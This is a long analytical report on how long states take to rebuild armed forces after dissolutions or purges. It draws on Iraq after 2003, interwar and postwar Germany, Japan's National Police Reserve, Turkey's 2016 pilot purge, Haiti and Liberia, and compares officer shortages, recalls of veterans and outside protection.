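| April 2004 | 200,000 | All Iraqi forces on paper, with at most 5,000 fully trained and equipped | About five months planned for an army battalion; $3.29 billion approved for all forces in November 2003 |
| Late 2009 | 151,000 | Army soldiers on duty in combat brigades (Knights) | 13 weeks' basic training since 2007; over $24 billion for all forces in the eight years from mid-2004 |
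| About 2010 | Almost 200,000 | Armed forces on paper (Gaub) | As above |
| May 2014 | 110,000 | Army soldiers on duty in combat brigades (Knights) | Training had declined after the American withdrawal |
| January 2015 | 54,000 | As above | Coalition training had resumed |
| January 2016 | 81,000 | As above | 12 to 15 weeks for new brigades |

### The shortage of officers and sergeants

In March 2008 Iraq had filled 73% of the army's officer posts and 69% of the posts for sergeants and other non-commissioned officers. Gaub, who takes these percentages from a Pentagon report, writes that the shortages would last until at least 2018, fifteen years after the dissolution. About 70% of the officers, and almost every general, had served in Saddam's forces.

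If these percentages describe the same force, men from the old army held about 51 of every 100 officer posts, new officers held about 22, and 27 were empty. Coverage was therefore at least about 50% five years after the dissolution. It may have been higher, since some former officers who were willing to serve and could have passed vetting may not have received an offer.

The vacancies were hardest to fill in the middle ranks. General Martin Dempsey, who had commanded the training mission, told Congress in June 2007 that "it's really difficult to grow majors, lieutenant colonels, and brigadier generals". The academies had been producing second lieutenants for about three years, and the first of these would have had about fourteen years' service in 2018. The forecast date of 2018 is therefore roughly what one would expect if the academies had to supply most of the missing majors and lieutenant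 colonels.

In the meantime the army depended on recalls. Large numbers of officers from the old army had returned after 2005, because building an army without them was too slow. But only four years after the dissolution, Dempsey warned that "the pool of qualified recalls is beginning to thin out".

Age can explain little of such a rapid decline. The army was growing fast and had already taken many of the willing men, while others had emigrated, died or joined the insurgents. Others were still in Iraq and under arms. In 2006 and 2007 many Sunni tribesmen and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda and allied with the Americans, who organised them as the Sons of Iraq and paid them about $300 a month. By early 2008 they numbered more than 100,000, and Zorri reports that many of their leaders had been officers and soldiers under Saddam. SIGIR put the programme's cost at about $370 million, enough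 to pay 100,000 men for a year.

So a quarter of the army's officer posts were empty while former officers were leading armed men in their own neighbourhoods. These men were fit and willing to fight, and at least some were competent, but the Sunni leaders and the Shia-led government did not trust each other. In Iraq, lost trust seems to have reduced the number of former officers who could be recalled much faster than age or fading skill did.

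### Old senior officers and new junior ones

Most of the recalled officers were colonels or above, while nearly all the new ones were in junior or middle posts. The senior men were mainly Sunni and had trained in Saddam's army, which followed Soviet methods. The officers below them were younger, at least half were Shia, and American instructors had taught them to make their own decisions. The older men relied on strict hierarchy and heavy artillery, and gave subordinates little chance to comment. Many also saw the disbanding of their old army as a national humiliation and distrusted the foreigners who were building the new one.

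Recalling former officers therefore brought back their habits as well as their expertise. Gaub describes senior officers who avoided responsibility and seldom gave politicians frank advice, as they had learned to do under Saddam. Some, however, warned publicly that the army was not ready for the Americans to leave in 2011. Junior officers still had good reason to wonder whether their superiors wanted to hear about problems such as a gap in a cordon.

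Further education might have brought the two groups closer together, but it reached the senior ranks late. According to the Iraq Inquiry, three academies introduced a year-long course for new officers in 2006, and by early 2007 a National Defence University was beginning to run staff colleges and a defence college. Gaub, who interviewed the deans of two colleges for senior officers, writes that these colleges became operational in 2011. Even then, only a few of the defence college's 30 students were high-ranking officers. Both accounts can be correct if the colleges existed for several years before they became operational.

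### A new defence ministry

The CPA planned to open a new defence ministry in April 2005, but the decision to return sovereignty in June 2004 brought the date forward by a year. It built the ministry in six months and gave Iraqis little influence over the design. It did not discuss the choice of minister with them, because it feared accusations of political bias. The ministry's new leaders attended a three-week course in Washington.

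Gaub writes that this was the first Iraqi defence ministry with a civilian staff and that it had no institutional memory. SIGIR, however, reports that former officers, mostly Sunnis, filled a third of the new civilian posts and virtually all the top military ones. They must have known a good deal about how an Iraqi army worked. But the old ministry also had files, budget routines and long-standing dealings with suppliers and other ministries, and the CPA could not recreate those by hiring experienced people.

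The weakness was most obvious in support and administration. Knights reports that the army needed about $360 million a year for maintenance but that the 2009 budget provided only $8.5 million. After a hiring freeze in August 2008, the ministry could create supply, medical or signals units only by taking men out of combat brigades. In *Responsible Partnership*, a study of the forces just before the American withdrawal, Salmoni (2011) found serious problems in planning, budgeting and procurement, and noted that individuals and institutions need time to learn such skills.

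The loss of the old staff may not explain all of these problems, because the Interior Ministry, which the CPA kept, had similar ones. According to SIGIR, it also lacked a body of competent middle managers. Looters had wrecked its buildings, and sectarian militias had infiltrated it by 2005. By 2011 the Federal Police, the ministry's paramilitary force, had 15% of the supply units it needed, compared with 40% for the army, which was under the Defense Ministry that the CPA had built from nothing.

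### The collapse at Mosul

American forces left at the end of 2011, before Iraq had replaced the aircraft, artillery, intelligence, transport and medical care they had supplied. Only two of the Iraqi army's fourteen divisions had a field artillery brigade. In March of that year, three years before Mosul fell, DJ Elliott, a military analyst whom Knights quotes, had predicted that the army would collapse in a conventional war. In May, Salmoni warned that the Iraqi forces could conduct local operations against insurgents but would have great difficulty attacking well-fortified ones without help.

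The army had 55 brigades in both 2009 and May 2014, but Knights estimates that the number of soldiers on duty fell by 27% over that period. Some officers had bought their posts and recovered the money by taking bribes from soldiers who wanted to stay at home. Insurgents murdered hundreds of off-duty soldiers and policemen and hundreds of their relatives. In September 2012 units from the south took nearly two weeks to reach the Syrian border. In April 2013 two brigades partly collapsed during a small uprising at Hawija.

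The Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014. Within days Iraq had permanently lost fourteen army brigades and six Federal Police brigades. Five more army brigades broke up and later re-formed. By January 2015 the army had about 54,000 soldiers on duty in combat brigades, 56,000 fewer than in May 2014. On Knights's assumptions, 38,000 of that drop came from the nineteen broken army brigades and the other 18,000 from brigades that had survived.

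### The Counter Terrorism Service and the Popular Mobilisation militias

Two forces held together much better that summer, although one had taken years to build and the other only weeks. The Counter Terrorism Service, Iraq's special operations force, grew out of small units that American special forces began training in 2003. The Americans selected the recruits carefully and went on operations with them for years. The service stayed small, with 8,250 men on duty in 2009 and, as a rough guess, 7,250 in May 2014, according to Knights. That was a loss of 12%, compared with the army's 27%. After Mosul fell, the service led the defence of the oil refinery at Bayji.

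The mentors were less successful at keeping the service out of politics. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, who governed from 2006 to 2014, moved the special forces headquarters from the defence ministry to his own office. Gaub writes that Maliki increasingly used the forces against political opponents, which earned them the nickname "Fedayeen Maliki", after Saddam's paramilitaries. In 2016 the service still had no legal basis or budget line of its own.

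The special forces' losses were also difficult to replace, because close mentoring loses some of its effectiveness if it is hurried much. Their strength fell to about 4,500 by January 2015. A year later it was back to 8,500, but Knights reports that they had lowered their selection and training standards to reach that number.

The Popular Mobilisation began in June 2014, when Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most senior Shia cleric, called on Iraqis to take up arms. Perhaps 120,000 men volunteered almost immediately. Existing Shia militias provided commanders, some of whom had recently fought in Syria. Knights writes that they were the only officers in Iraq with experience of that kind of war. Recruits trusted the commanders, and families believed they would not abandon their men.

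The volunteers helped to stop the Islamic State around Samarra and east of Fallujah, but they found it much harder to attack fortified cities. In March 2015 the militias fought their way into Tikrit, and more than 2,000 of them died in three weeks of street fighting, according to accounts Knights collected. After the government suspended the assault, regular forces, the Counter Terrorism Service and a volunteer division under the defence ministry cleared the city in five days with coalition support. Knights's casualty figures may be too high, because they come from interviews and he opposed making the militias permanent, but the contrast between the two assaults would still hold if the true number were half as large.

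The time a state needs to build a force depends greatly on what it wants the force to do. A few weeks were enough to put men in a defensive line close to places they cared about, under leaders they already trusted. Taking a mined city required engineers, artillery, air support and staff officers to coordinate them, which the Iraqi forces needed years and a great deal of foreign help to assemble.

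Raising men this quickly also reduced the government's control over them. Some militias looted Tikrit and abused civilians, and others sent fighters to Syria while Iraq was short of soldiers. In early 2016 the government was using fourteen army and police brigades, about 28,000 men, to patrol Baghdad. Knights says the government kept so many units there partly to stop the militias from gaining more power in the capital.

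### The recapture of Mosul and the forces in 2025 and 2026

Foreign trainers and aircraft returned after the collapse, and the US Congress approved $1.6 billion for training and equipment in the 2015 budget year. Knights estimates that the army's on-duty strength rose from 54,000 in January 2015 to 81,000 a year later. He used the same average of 1,500 soldiers per brigade in both years, so the whole increase comes from counting more brigades. The real increase may have been smaller, since he adds that much of the progress consisted of moving soldiers around and forming about a dozen small brigades of 1,000 men.

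Performance improved more clearly. In the battle for Ramadi, then ending in early 2016, the army led a force of about 13,000 soldiers, 3,000 men from the Counter Terrorism Service and 6,500 Federal Police. Its engineers crossed rivers and cleared minefields with equipment and training from the coalition. An Iraqi staff officer told Knights that the army could now take Mosul itself if the coalition supplied training and air support.

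The offensive against Mosul began in October 2016, and Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi declared victory in July 2017, three years after the city was lost and fourteen years after the army was dissolved. The Counter Terrorism Service did much of the street fighting, and the US Defense Department put the service's battle losses at 40%. Coalition aircraft supported the operation throughout. The victory is good evidence that the rebuilt forces could win a major battle with coalition air support, but it does not show how they would have done alone.

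In November 2016 the Iraqi parliament made the militias a permanent part of the armed forces, and the budget passed in 2023 provided for about 238,000 members. This payroll figure is more than ten times Knights's estimate of 22,500 militiamen in units fit for offensive combat in January 2016. Iraq therefore entered 2025 with a very large militia force alongside the army, the Federal Police and the Counter Terrorism Service. The militias' leaders have their own political parties and, in several cases, close ties to Iran.

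In September 2024 the American and Iraqi governments announced that the coalition's mission would end in most of Iraq by September 2025 and in the rest by September 2026. Under that timetable, Iraqi forces would have to manage without a coalition based in the country for the first time since 2014. Payrolls and withdrawal dates are poor guides to how well they would do. After the previous American withdrawal, the army's weakness took two and a half years to become obvious to everyone.

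### Why the army collapsed in 2014

Gaub thinks the main cause of the collapse was the bad relationship between civilian leaders and the army, and Knights blames a failure of political and military leadership. A parliamentary inquiry held about 30 senior officials, including Maliki, chiefly responsible for the loss of Mosul. These judgments largely agree, but they reflect several problems, only some of which had much to do with the dissolution.

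Maliki had some reason to fear his generals. Iraq had seen six coups and countercoups and seven failed attempts since 1932. He protected himself by running the forces through an office outside any legal framework, telephoning orders directly to officers, and calling appointments temporary so that parliament could not block them. He also placed informants in the officer corps. Such measures can ruin an old army as well as a new one. Saddam had used similar measures, and most of his army, which was more than eighty years old, went home in 2003, though it faced a far stronger enemy.

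Sectarian and party appointments directly weakened the forces at Mosul, where Maliki's loyalists had replaced the Kurdish officers in the city's two divisions. Elsewhere, political parties had put untrained men in command of units. Whether soldiers shared a sect with residents mattered less consistently. Gaub points out that largely Shia units collapsed in largely Shia Basra in 2008.

Corruption explains much of the gap between the army's strength on paper and the number of men present when the attack came. It was already widespread in 2009, when the army was at its most effective. American supervision limited the harm then, but the supervisors had left by 2014.

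The rushed training of 2005 to 2007 weakened the whole force, especially its sergeants and junior officers, but it cannot explain why some units broke and others did not. Soldiers, police and Sunni tribesmen held Ramadi without reinforcement for seventeen months after the first attack, until May 2015. Many of the regular soldiers there had presumably taken the same short courses as those in the units that broke in Mosul.

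The effects that can be attributed to the dissolution with reasonable confidence came long before the collapse of 2014. The dissolution ended the state's legal hold over trained men, and many officers did not return for about two years. It also left the state without a working defence ministry when the insurgency began. It probably made the 2014 collapse more likely as well, since an army with more experienced majors and colonels might have kept some units together when their generals failed. But this is an inference, and Maliki could have dismissed or bypassed those officers too.

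The dissolution also only partly explains the long shortage of officers. Much of the shortage arose because Iraq raised its target for the army's size roughly fivefold in the middle of a war. The army of 40,000 planned in 2003 would have needed about a fifth as many officers as one of 200,000. In 2008, recalled officers alone filled about half the officer posts in a force approaching the larger size. That was more than enough for the army originally planned, at least in total, although too many were colonels and generals.

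The dissolution does not account for all of the $25 billion or the fifteen years to 2018, because both also covered fighting an insurgency and building a much larger force. The forecast that gave the 2018 date was also made before the losses at Mosul. No Iraqi army that kept its officers fought the same war, so Iraq's record alone cannot show how much sooner such an army would have been ready.

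## Forces rebuilt from veterans or a retained core: Germany, Japan and Turkey

Iraq's worst shortage was of majors and lieutenant colonels, who take far longer to develop than soldiers. An officer normally starts as a lieutenant and qualifies for each post by serving in the ones below it. Few enter at a higher rank. In the United States, those who do are typically doctors, lawyers, chaplains and others recruited for their civilian skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*.

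### How long each rank takes to produce

The Louisiana National Guard's career chart, *ARNG Road to Success Pyramid* (2023), shows that an officer usually commands a company after about 4 years of service, becomes a battalion's second-in-command or operations officer after about 11, commands a battalion after about 17 and reaches a colonel's post after about 22. The timetable in the active American army is almost the same. A table in Fandom's *Defense Officer Personnel Management Act*, credited there to the Congressional Research Service, puts promotion to major at 9 to 11 years, to lieutenant colonel at 15 to 17 and to colonel at 21 to 23.

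Sergeants' careers vary more, but the senior sergeant of an American company has usually served for at least 15 years. Fighter pilots need two or three years of training before they join a squadron and several more before they can lead a formation.

A state with more money can train recruits faster by running many courses at once. With five times as many instructors and firing ranges, it can train five times as many recruits in the same three months. It can also shorten the course a little by giving each recruit more practice per day.

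A colonel learns mostly by doing a series of jobs, and the number of those jobs is limited. The Louisiana chart has 76 key posts at company commander's level, each held for one to two years, so between 38 and 76 captains a year can gain that experience. It has 31 posts at battalion commander's level, each held for two years, which is enough for about 15 officers a year. Paying for more lieutenants would not raise these numbers. To raise them, the Guard would need more battalions, which would need experienced commanders from the start.

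Only part of the 22 years it takes to become a colonel is learning time. The U.S. Code requires three years' service in each of the ranks of captain, major and lieutenant colonel before an officer can be considered for the next. Adding the minimum periods for lieutenants in Fandom's table gives 12.5 years from first commission to colonel. The other nine or ten years come from personnel policy and waiting for vacancies. *The Defense Officer Personnel Management Act*, a critical study of the American promotion law, argues that the law's time-based rules have repeatedly kept the army from meeting its needs, and that in the 1990s the army had to ask for key provisions to be suspended.

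An army expanding quickly could therefore cut the usual promotion time by nearly half and still meet the legal minimums, and armies at war promote even faster. But it would have less time to find out which officers are good at the job. Fandom's table gives target selection rates of 80% for major, 70% for lieutenant colonel and 50% for colonel. At those rates, only 28 of every 100 captains would become colonels, even if none resigned. An army that expands rapidly has to promote many of the other 72.

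### Germany after 1919

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and banned the general staff. To stop Germany from building a large trained reserve, the treaty required soldiers to enlist for 12 years and officers to serve for 25.

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, used these long terms to prepare it for expansion. Privates learned to lead sections, sergeants learned to lead platoons, and officers studied the work of commanders one or two levels above them. The banned general staff continued its work under a harmless name, the Truppenamt ("troop office"). The army also kept up skills it could not practise at home by training officers on aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union, where it had a flying school at Lipetsk (Deist 1977, *Zum Problem der deutschen Aufrüstung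 1933-1936*).

A retained core of this kind could supply leaders but not the mass of soldiers, for whom Germany still relied on veterans of the war. In 1925 the army's organisation department warned that from 1931, when a man who was 20 at the armistice would turn 33, there would no longer be enough trained year groups to mobilise. German planners thus expected to have too few veterans to recall for the lower ranks about 13 years after the war, even though many officers from that war were still serving.

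In late 1932 the German government approved a cautious expansion of the army. After Hitler took power, the army adopted much larger targets and repeatedly brought forward the deadlines for meeting them.

| Plan | Target | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1932 | 144,000 professionals, plus 85,000 short-service men trained each year | April 1938 | Replaced after a year |
| December 1933 | 300,000 men in 21 divisions | March 1938 | 280,000 men by February 1935 |
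| March 1935 | 36 divisions | Autumn 1939 | 36 infantry and 3 armoured divisions by autumn 1936 |

German generals disagreed about how fast to expand the army. In spring 1934 Colonel Friedrich Fromm proposed forming all 21 divisions by that October. Ludwig Beck, head of the Truppenamt, and Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander, blocked him. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Beck wanted to grow in stages because an army of 100,000 could not quickly produce effective cadres for training and command. He and Fritsch also resisted Hitler's demand for 36 divisions by autumn 1935, but they soon shortened their own timetable by three years.

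The figures support Beck. By 1936 the army had about 550,000 men. At the treaty's ratio of one officer to 25 men, it needed 22,000 officers, and the original 4,000 could fill fewer than one in five of those posts. Germany found the rest by recalling retired officers, taking over policemen and promoting sergeants. The promotions took experienced sergeants away from the recruits.

Training also weakened the units that provided the instructors. In June 1933 Hitler gave the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, a year to train 250,000 of its men, and the army sent teams to help. Deist writes that this and the army's other training work reduced the army's own ability to function to a barely tolerable degree. In December the army decided to bring its instructors back. Deist also describes a growing shortage of officers and sergeants and falling standards of training, though he thinks the lack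 of a coordinated plan for weapons production was a more serious problem.

Within three years of the December 1933 decision, Germany had expanded a small professional army into 39 divisions, though the army's quality fell. It did not have to fight a major war with them until 1939. Nobody could have repeated this expansion with scattered veterans alone, because it depended on officers who had worked together continuously since 1919.

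### West Germany, 1945 to 1965

The Wehrmacht, the armed forces of Nazi Germany, surrendered in May 1945, and the Allies disbanded all of it. West Germany had no army until November 1955, when the first volunteers joined the Bundeswehr. It did have an armed border police from 1951, and more than 9,000 of its men transferred to the new army in 1956.

Planning began long before recruitment. In May 1950 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer appointed a former general, Gerhard Graf von Schwerin, as his security adviser. The Korean War broke out a month later and made the Western Allies much keener to have German troops. According to Zeitgeschichte-online, a German history site, military experts met secretly from 6 to 9 October at Himmerod, a monastery in the Eifel hills, while the Allied law on demilitarisation was still in force. The Bundeswehr's own history says they were former Wehrmacht officers and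 met at Adenauer's request.

Their memorandum of about 40 pages proposed an army of twelve divisions. It also listed the officers' conditions: the Allies had to release soldiers convicted of war crimes, and the "defamation" of German soldiers had to stop. Like the Iraqi lieutenant colonels who refused to serve without their old rank, these officers would return only if their standing was restored, but they had a stronger bargaining position because both Adenauer and the Americans needed them.

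A small government department, the Blank Office, then worked on the plans for five years and became the defence ministry in 1955. Adenauer had chosen two former Wehrmacht generals, Hans Speidel and Adolf Heusinger, as military advisers, and both became generals again. *Konrad Adenauer's Military Advisors* (Pournelle, 1989) uses their appointment to examine the political relations between the officer corps and the new state. By the time recruits arrived, the future leaders of the Bundeswehr had been working together for years, whereas Iraq's new defence ministry had six months to prepare.

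A special committee examined all applicants for posts of colonel and above and rejected roughly one in ten. The Bundeswehr had taken in 44 senior Wehrmacht officers by 1957, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site. The site also repeats a remark attributed to Adenauer: "I don’t think NATO would accept 18-year-old generals."

Below the generals, the new army relied even more heavily on the old one. In 1959 about 12,400 of its 14,900 officers, or 83%, had been officers in the Wehrmacht or the Reichswehr. A captain who was 30 at the end of the war was 40 when the Bundeswehr was founded, a normal age for a major or lieutenant colonel. After ten years out of uniform, these men were out of practice but not too old to serve. A later section covers tests of individual skill after a break.

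The lost decade affected the junior ranks more. Hardly anyone under 27 had served in the war, so most young lieutenants and sergeants had to be trained from scratch. On the American promotion timetable, a lieutenant commissioned in 1956 would have become a major in about 1967. Until then, the wartime generation had to fill nearly all the posts above captain.

West Germany's new forces grew much more slowly than planned. The government had promised its allies about 500,000 men within roughly three years. At the end of 1956 it had about 66,000, against a target of 96,000 for that date, and a new defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, extended the schedule. The first three divisions came under NATO command in 1957, but the twelfth did so only in 1965. West Germany had plenty of experienced senior officers, but that was not enough to make rebuilding quick. Shortages of barracks, equipment and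 volunteers caused much of the delay.

The recalled officers also brought old arguments with them. The Bundeswehr adopted the principle of *Innere Führung*, under which constitutional values also apply inside the army. Bald's *Die gespaltene Ausrichtung der Bundeswehr* describes a dispute between reformers and traditionalists that lasted for the army's first 50 years, and finds that the Himmerod memorandum already contained the compromise between them. The split resembles the one between Iraq's old colonels and new lieutenants, but the West German army was not at war during its dispute.

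Chemins de mémoire notes that East Germany included far fewer high-ranking Wehrmacht officers in its forces than West Germany did. A state could evidently build an army with less help from the old leadership, at least when it had Soviet divisions on its territory and Soviet advisers to learn from.

### Japan, 1945 to 1954

Japan had been without an army for five years when the Korean War began. American troops occupied and defended the country, and the occupation authorities had barred former career officers from public posts. On 8 July 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, ordered the Japanese government to form a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. *The Korean War and The National Police Reserve of Japan* (Kuzuhara, 2006) shows from American and Japanese records that the police name and terminology disguised what American planners meant to be a military force.

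Ordinary recruits were easy to find, with more than five applicants for each place. Applications opened on 13 August, the first men enrolled ten days later, and by 12 October the force had 74,158 men. Just over half of those who joined had a military background.

Everyone entered at the lowest rank, and at first the force had no officers. Headquarters appointed temporary officers, who wore armbands, and the men complained that headquarters had picked these officers for their spoken English. MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, had asked a former colonel, Takushiro Hattori, to list about 400 suitable army officers. MacArthur decided not to use any who were still under the ban. The government chose 800 officers from the general public, with 13 candidates for each post, and appointed another 200 on the recommendation of officials. Keizo Hayashi, a civil servant from the old Home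 Ministry, took command.

The Americans tried to close the gap with short courses. They selected 320 recruits for four weeks of weapons and platoon leader training, then sent the best 40 on a six-week staff course taught through interpreters. Graduates became majors and served as battalion commanders or staff officers. American officers normally needed 11 to 17 years' service to hold such posts. The graduates could run a camp, but nobody thought they could command a battalion in battle.

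General Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur in April 1951, had just watched poor leadership cripple the South Korean army and saw the same danger in Japan. On 23 May he told Washington that thousands of former officers up to the rank of major could become available, but warned that the most senior posts would remain without competent men. He wrote that Japan would have to depend on troops with inadequately skilled senior staff for two or three years, and he recommended lifting the ban for officers up to colonel.

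Japan readmitted them in stages:

- In June 1951 it enrolled 245 men from the last wartime classes of the military academy, who became lieutenants. Officials had chosen them as the least marked by the old army's thinking, but they had too little experience to make good mid-ranking officers.
- On 1 October it appointed 405 former officers as majors and lieutenant colonels.
- On 5 December it added 407 company officers.
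- In July 1952, after long opposition from Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida and from civilian officials, it brought back 11 former colonels.

By the end of 1951, former career officers held about one in five of some 5,000 officer posts. Many more would probably have joined. According to an American intelligence report in CIA files, every former officer above lieutenant colonel was concerned with rearmament, although they knew they were still under the ban. When the force expanded to 110,000 in 1952, 8,444 people with military experience applied for 1,915 posts.

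Kuzuhara credits the returning officers with giving the force an organised command structure. Their arrival coincided with better weapons and longer training, so their separate effect is hard to measure. Units trained as battalions from June 1951 but did not train as regiments until June 1952, about 22 months after the first recruits arrived. Tank and howitzer training began in April 1952. American planners expected the force to reach combat readiness in nine to eleven months if former officers returned or if most of the vehicles came from the United States. They regarded the supply of experienced people as one of the main limits on speed.

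Up to 975 American advisers supervised the force and allowed it no independence in training. The 8,500 men it lost in its first year included former soldiers who left because they resented this supervision. The officers who returned later adapted better. Hattori's circle had already written a long critique of the old army's methods, including its reliance on infantry and its neglect of supply. A dispute over Japanese and American doctrine peaked in about 1961. The three men who led the debate were all among the 11 recalled colonels, and one of them, by then chief of staff, settled it in favour of the American approach. So recalled officers do not always restore old habits, though defeat had given these men a strong reason to reconsider theirs.

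American protection during these years had a serious gap. The last American division in Japan left for Korea in September 1950, and the two National Guard divisions that replaced it did not begin arriving until April 1951. For about seven months Japan's ground defense was little more than a police reserve armed with carbines, though no enemy landed. The force became the Ground Self-Defense Force in 1954, nine years after the surrender and four years after the first recruits joined.

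### Turkey after the purge of 2016

Some Turkish air force pilots took part in the attempted coup of July 2016, and the government afterwards dismissed hundreds of airmen. The air force kept its bases, aircraft, training schools and most of its organisation. Turkey is therefore a useful test of how quickly a state can replace people with one scarce skill.

Published figures for the number of pilots Turkey lost differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to Turkey's defence minister, the government had dismissed 265 pilots. The Atlantic Council's *Turkey’s fighter pilot problems* puts the number at more than 300 F-16 pilots alone, and Arabian Aerospace's *Turkey faces serious test over training capabilities* cites media reports of 600 to 716 pilots arrested or purged. StrategyPage's *Turkey Loses Its F-16 Surge Mojo* (2016) counts 274 combat pilots lost. StrategyPage and the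 Atlantic Council both say the number of pilots per F-16 fell from 1.25 to 0.8.

That fall is too small to match the reported losses. Turkey had 240 F-16s and 49 older F-4s, according to *Depleted by coup, Turkish air force seeks to lure back seasoned pilots*, a Reuters report reprinted by Dawn. A drop from 1.25 to 0.8 on 240 aircraft means a loss of 108 pilots. Arabian Aerospace reports that 378 pilots were assigned to both types in May 2016. If all 265 dismissed pilots had come from this group, 113 would have remained, or 0.39 per aircraft, which matches Arabian Aerospace's figure of less than 0.4. Either many of the dismissed pilots flew transport aircraft or helicopters or had desk jobs, or the shortage was about twice as bad as the usual ratio suggests.

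The University of Plymouth's *The Post-Coup Purge of Turkey's Air Force* (2016) discusses using Turkey's seven tanker aircraft to refuel fighters in the air, so that the air force could keep a patrol going with fewer pilots. A NATO diplomat told Reuters that Turkey had not changed its commitments to the alliance's operations.

In September 2016 the Turkish air force also publicly appealed to former pilots to return, but few did, according to Reuters. Of six eligible pilots Reuters interviewed, one said he would go back. The recall pool had looked almost ideal because the pilots had left recently and were still flying, though not in fighters. After a 2012 law shortened compulsory service, 251 experienced pilots had resigned, and many former military pilots were flying for airlines.

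A year later the government tried to force former pilots to return, while dismissing 25 more, Al-Monitor (2017) reported. Under the new decree, 330 former pilots would lose their civil licences unless they returned for four years, according to 19FortyFive. A Turkish Airlines captain told reporters that his colleagues had bought houses in Istanbul and found schools for their children, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema (2017). The state needed the pilots' skills, but after a year of arrests and dismissals they had little reason to trust their former employer.

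Nobody has published a reliable date for Turkey's recovery. In 2016 Al-Monitor's contributor expected it to take at least two years, and the decree of September 2017 suggests that recruitment and ordinary training had not closed the gap by then. The Middle East Forum's *Pilot Purges Following 2016 Coup Attempt Still Weaken Turkish Air Force* claims that the shortage still hampered F-16 and F-4 operations years later, but the organisation is a persistent critic of the Turkish government. A later article in Proto Thema mentions unconfirmed reports that the air force had gradually recalled more than 600 prosecuted pilots. If it did, the government solved part of its problem by taking back people it had called traitors. The article adds that the defence ministry had asked to extend compulsory service from 15 years to 21.

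The purge was only one cause of Turkey's pilot shortage. In May 2016, before the coup attempt, the country was already 554 pilots short, including 190 for fast jets. Any estimate of the recovery time has to allow for that earlier shortage.

### Veterans, posts and protection

The table's figure of 22,000 officer posts for 1936 assumes the treaty's ratio of officers to men. West Germany had around 260,000 former career officers and sergeants for about 167,000 such posts, if a third of the planned 500,000 places were for officers and sergeants. The 260,000 excludes wartime reserve officers and sergeants, who were much more numerous.

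| Case | Interruption | Experienced people and posts | Outside protection | Time to a usable force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany from 1933 | None | 4,000 serving officers for about 22,000 posts in 1936 | None | About 3 years to 39 divisions, with falling training standards |
| West Germany | 10 years | 260,000 former career officers and sergeants for about 167,000 posts | Allied, later NATO, troops | 2 years to three divisions, 10 years to twelve |
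| Japan | 5 years | 4.4 experienced applicants for each post in 1952 | American forces, with a gap in 1950–51 | About 2 years to regimental exercises |
| Turkey | None | Up to 330 former pilots for at least 265 vacancies | NATO membership | Probably more than 2 years |

The share of posts a state can fill with veterans depends on how many veterans there are per post and how many of them it can get back. Turkey had about 1.25 former pilots for each of the minister's 265 vacancies. If one in six was willing to return, as in Reuters' tiny sample, they would have filled about 21% of the vacancies. Japan in 1952 could have turned away three-quarters of its experienced applicants and still filled every post with a veteran.

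A large surplus of veterans makes up for a long interruption. West Germany waited twice as long as Japan to rearm and could still fill most of its posts with wartime officers. Both countries had this surplus because they had recently had millions of men under arms and then built much smaller forces. A state that dismissed a peacetime force and later rebuilt it to the same size would start with about one veteran per post, and would have a gap for everyone who had died, grown too old, emigrated or refused to return.

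Protection mattered almost as much. West Germany could spend five years planning and another ten forming its divisions because allied armies were stationed on its territory throughout. Japan could try out civilian commanders first and correct the mistake a year later. Iraq had foreign troops too, but its recruits had to fight an insurgency before they had finished training. West Germany and Japan therefore show how well rebuilding can go under favourable conditions, and even they took years to build a force able to fight a major enemy.

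## Forces rebuilt mostly without their former members: Haiti, Liberia, Georgia and Syria

Governments in Haiti, Liberia, Georgia and Syria distrusted members of the old forces and recruited mostly people who had not served in them. West Germany and Japan, by contrast, eventually took back many of their veterans, though they had far more veterans than posts.

### Haiti

The Haitian army had about 7,000 men when American troops landed in September 1994 to restore President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom its generals had overthrown three years earlier. The army also did nearly all of the country's policing, so Haiti lost both its soldiers and its police when Aristide disbanded it in early 1995. The constitution still provided for an army.

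Most former soldiers could not join the Haitian National Police, which replaced Haiti's army. About 3,000 vetted soldiers served as interim police until the end of 1995, and some then transferred to the new force. The other recruits were mainly young civilians, who took a four-month course that the American Justice Department designed. By early 1996 about 5,000 had completed it. The course was too short to prepare police chiefs, so the government gave many senior posts to newcomers or former army officers. American troops, and then a United Nations (UN) mission of about 6,000 soldiers, kept order in the meantime.

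After a year the new police could patrol the main towns with that support. After five years the peacekeepers had left, many policemen had resigned or lost their jobs, politicians interfered in appointments, and drug traffickers bribed officers to ignore their activities. In February 2004 a few hundred rebels, many of them former soldiers, drove the police out of Haiti's second city, Cap-Haïtien. One of their leaders, Guy Philippe, had been a police commander. Aristide left the country, and UN troops returned that year and stayed until 2017.

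President Jovenel Moïse revived the army in 2017 and chose its commanders from among the officers of the old one. A lieutenant who was 25 in 1995 was 47 by then, and a colonel who was 45 was 67. After 22 years, there were still enough former officers to form a small high command, but hardly any were fit to lead a platoon. The army had between one and two thousand soldiers in 2025, when gangs controlled most of the capital. In September 2025 the UN Security Council authorised a foreign force of about 5,500 to fight the gangs. At the start of 2026, Haiti's army could therefore guard buildings and support the police but had no prospect of retaking Port-au-Prince alone.

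Poverty, weak courts, the 2010 earthquake and Moïse's murder in 2021 would have strained any Haitian police force. The 2004 revolt is more closely connected to the dissolution of Haiti's army, because many of the rebels were men Aristide had dismissed.

### Liberia

Liberia's army was one of several armed groups that killed civilians during the civil wars of 1989 to 2003. Under the peace agreement, the transitional government dismissed all of the army's roughly 14,000 members in 2005, including men who had joined before the wars. Recruitment for a new army began in early 2006.

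Former soldiers and rebels could apply, but they had to pass the same tests as everyone else. DynCorp, an American contractor, checked applicants' health, fitness and literacy, and investigators looked into their pasts. The recruiters also published applicants' photographs and invited people to report anyone they recognised from the wars. More than 12,000 people applied for about 2,000 places. Such vetting suits a small force, because an army of 50,000 would have needed either many more investigators or weaker checks.

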